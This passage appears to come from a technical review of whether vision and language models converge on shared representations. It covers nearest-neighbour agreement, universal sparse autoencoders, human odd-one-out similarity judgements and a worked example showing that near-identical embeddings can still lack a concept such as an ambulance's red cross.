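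Even the result about neighbours depends on the size of the picture collection. In a collection of 1,024, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and the same picture of a car may be among them for two models because the collection has nothing more similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

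| Pictures to choose from | Match among ten neighbours | Match for the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure doesn't collapse for every pair. The score for vision and language stayed stable when the list of neighbours always covered the closest 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that, on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent ones did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported.

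One of their own results fits this conclusion less well. They compared how models order pairs of ImageNet pictures by distance. Across all pairs, agreement between vision and language models reached 51–58% of the level that vision models reach with one another. For pairs within the same class, where the distinctions are finer, it reached 77–85%. The agreement evidently includes fine structure, although richer captions stopped improving it after 100 to 250 words.

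### Features that several models share

A method that lists candidates needs individual features, and two models may place similar pictures near each other without sharing a given feature. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from captioned pictures) and a ViT that learned from ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a dictionary of 6,144 features. Each training step encodes pictures with one randomly chosen model's encoder, then uses the resulting code to reconstruct all three models' activations. This rewards features that are useful for several models.

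An entropy score measured how evenly each feature was active across the three models. A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features scored at the top of the scale, and a second group clustered around 0.6.

A feature could be active equally often in each model but respond to different pictures, and so mean different things. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a feature active in one model was active in the other two for the same part of the same picture. The figure was 50–80% for roughly the 100 most important features. Overall, it was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

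Some features were active only in DINOv2, including ones that responded to converging perspective lines, depth, and scenes angled to the left or right. A user who sorted pictures by camera angle might therefore get the right candidate from DINOv2 but not from the other two models. Shared features included dogs' faces, bolts, and colours such as yellow and blue.

Only 23–38% of the shared dictionary's features closely matched a feature in an SAE trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But Paulo and Belrose found large differences even between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance.

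Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared far more models without making them share a dictionary. For each of 162 vision models, they calculated the similarity between every pair of 22,248 object pictures and summarised those similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a weight of zero or more, so a dimension for food would give high weights to bread and apples. They matched each dimension one to one with its closest counterpart in every other model, subtracted the agreement expected by chance, and averaged the results to get what they call the dimension's universality.

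Even the most universal dimension scored only 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84. People then looked at the top pictures for 1,059 of the dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. They could find no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped pictures at least partly by the kind of object. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared a few networks and found mostly visual dimensions, such as colour and texture.

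A program could rank candidate features by how widely they recur across models, since a feature that recurs is more likely to mean something to a person. Discarding the less universal features would be risky. Purely visual dimensions were about equally common at every level of universality, so a program that kept only the most universal features might keep "tank" and lose "bright". Dimensions specific to one model also contributed as much to that model's similarities as the universal ones did.

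### The odd one out

To compare models with people, psychologists show someone three pictures and ask which is least like the other two. The answer shows which similarity mattered most to that person. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table, where the tomato and milk go together as food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine as a drink.

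The main dataset, THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. To score a model, a program finds which two of the three pictures have the most similar embeddings and takes the remaining picture as the model's answer. Random guessing would match the human choice 33% of the time.

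People often disagree, so no model can match all of their answers, and researchers define the highest achievable score, or ceiling, in different ways. Suppose 70% of people choose one picture, 20% another and 10% the third. One ceiling is how often two people chosen at random agree, which here is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54%. Another is the score of a model that always gives the most popular answer, which here is 70%. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) uses the second. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses a third, how often the most popular answer stays the same when people repeat the test, and reports it as 86.3%.

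Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements and used it to judge many new sets of three pictures. They fine-tuned other vision models on the teacher's answers to bring them closer to people, then tested them on new human judgements at several levels of detail. The 2024 preprint of the same title reports that the fine-tuned models matched people's choices 65.7–68.6% of the time for broad similarities, while people agreed with each other 61.9% of the time. For boundaries between classes, the models did so 93.1–94.2% of the time, and agreement between people was 89.2%. On fine distinctions, the models matched people's choices 58.9–62.9% of the time.

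A model can score above the human figure by predicting the most popular answer, so a higher score doesn't mean that it is more humanlike than a person. Fine-tuning nearly doubled one model's score for broad similarities, to 68.6%, so the model started at about 35%, barely above guessing. A capable pretrained model's similarities can therefore be quite unlike people's. Because fine-tuning changed the network, the later score doesn't show that the original embedding already contained the right distinctions.

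People also judge similarity differently depending on what else they can see, but a fixed distance between embeddings ignores that context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* started with three models that others had already aligned with people. These models matched 57–58% of the choices people made in the context of other pictures, and 67–69% when the similarity measure could depend on that context.

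Results for multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, are mixed. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, several small open models almost always chose the same position on the object test, so they scored about 39%, the score of a program that always does so. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared multimodal embeddings with human judgements about which items are more alike. Agreement was 58.5–63.5% between pictures, 51.5–56.1% between pictures and text, and lower still between texts. The comparison between pictures used only 100 items, so each of its figures could be wrong by about ten points.

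The instructions also limit what such tests can show about concepts. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) prompts models to focus only on the object and ignore the background, so a model could match people perfectly on this task without any concept of sunny weather.

### Three explanations of convergence

Models could resemble one another because any good learner finds the same structure in the world, because they learned from much the same data, or because they have similar architectures and objectives. Mahner and colleagues separated some of these explanations by comparing models that differ in only one respect.

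| What differed | What stayed roughly the same | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (64 models) | Training on ImageNet labels | No significant difference |
| Training task (23 models) | Architecture and pictures | Large; highest for recognising objects and scenes |
| Size of the ImageNet collection (12 models) | Type of architecture | No significant difference |
| Web collection (7 CLIP models) | Architecture and objective | Very little variation |
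| Kind of picture (4 models) | Architecture and objective | 0.056 for faces only, 0.102–0.106 for varied objects |

The paper concludes that no single factor accounts for universality. This is reasonable for architecture, since shared dimensions appear across very different designs and untrained networks have almost none. The conclusion has less support for the training objective, because changing only the training task had a large effect. Several of the other comparisons involved a dozen models or fewer, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

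Shared data is the hardest explanation to rule out. The smaller ImageNet collection is essentially part of the larger one, and the seven web collections contain similar material. The face-only model also shows that the kind of picture matters. Comparing vision models with language models may not rule out shared data either. One learns from pixels and the other from words, but people put both the pictures and the text on the web, and they tend to photograph what they write about. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement on broad categories.

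The best evidence that shared concepts reflect structure in the world comes from animals and people, who didn't learn to see from web pictures. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%. The difference is real, but both figures are close to what guessing would achieve. The pictures also showed objects chosen because they matter to people, and Huh and colleagues note that researchers often design models to resemble humans.

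A cleaner experiment would be to train the same architectures on unselected recordings, such as continuous video from cameras on wild animals, and compare them with models trained on web photographs. If the same features appeared in both, shared data would be a much less likely explanation for the similarity. Even then, the models might agree on the wrong concept, for instance by sharing a single feature for "bright tank". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure doesn't establish what a representation is about.

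### Almost identical embeddings, one missing concept

High similarity between a model and a person, or between two models, doesn't establish coverage. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 photographs of military vehicles, and ten of them show an ambulance with a small red cross. Model B ignores the cross. For each ambulance, the collection also has a photograph of the same vehicle without a cross, and model B gives the two the same embedding ψ(*x*). Model A has one additional coordinate, *r*(*x*), which is 1 if there is a cross and 0 otherwise:

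φ(*x*) = (ψ(*x*), *r*(*x*)).

The distance between two pictures is exactly the same in both models unless only one of the pictures has a cross, which is the case for 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 of the almost 50 million pairs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Distances that are identical in A and B | 99.8% |
| Match among ten nearest neighbours | about 0.998 or higher |
| Random sets of three with no ambulance | 99.7% |
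| Best accuracy on ambulances and their twins, model A | 100% |
| Best accuracy on ambulances and their twins, model B | 50% |

The second row assumes that ambulances appear among other pictures' neighbours about as often as any other vehicle. The two models are far more alike than any vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared. But if the user's label means "ambulance", a head on model A can identify ambulances from the last coordinate alone, while every classifier on model B misclassifies one picture in each pair of twins. Accuracy on the whole collection would not reveal this failure either, because a classifier that never predicts "ambulance" is right 99.9% of the time.

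Perfect agreement on comparisons would be a stronger condition. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a proof that two models agree on every question of the form "is *a* closer to *b* or to *c*?" exactly when their lists of nearest neighbours match at every length. The proof assumes that no two pictures are equally far from a third. The ambulances and their twins break this assumption in model B, so the proof doesn't cover a missing distinction of this kind.

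Low similarity doesn't show that a concept is missing, either. If someone multiplies the embeddings by an invertible matrix *M*, the neighbours can change completely, but every linear head still has an exact equivalent:

(*M*⁻ᵀ*w*) · (*M*φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*).

Two models could therefore share few neighbours and still support exactly the same linear concepts. This kind of score, including the 0.008 that Koepke and colleagues found, isn't evidence for or against a model's coverage.

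Similarity between models also depends on the data used to compare them, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. In the THINGS judgements, each object has one photograph, so no one compares a dog facing left with the same dog facing right. Collecting more judgements about the same photographs wouldn't add that comparison. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 judgements from each of 77 language models, but it too compares the overall arrangement of concepts.

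### Testing coverage directly

A direct test would start with concepts from people who might use the program, collected before they see what the model can propose. For each concept, researchers would gather examples in which the obvious rival concepts vary independently, such as ambulances and other vehicles in the same places and light. They would train a linear head on many labels and test it on new, balanced examples. A second person would label the same examples to show how well people agree on the concept. If that person matches the original labels 90% of the time, a head that scores 88% has captured the concept about as well as anyone could expect. A score of 55% would probably mean that linear heads miss the concept.

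The selection method in Liu and Jiang chooses encoders by how well the similarities between their embeddings match a task's labels. It worked better than choosing encoders only for their differences from one another. The method helps, but it can't replace balanced examples, since an encoder that captured only brightness could match the labels on the tank pictures just as well.

Researchers would then have to check how often the method proposes each concept from a small labelled set. If an embedding supports 85% of people's concepts, and the method lists 60% of those from 20 labels, users would find the concept they meant only 51% of the time.

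The results should also be reported separately for each kind of user. Suppose the test includes 180 everyday concepts, of which the model supports 171, and 20 concepts from specialists, of which it supports six. Its overall coverage would be 88.5%, but it would lack 70% of the specialists' concepts.
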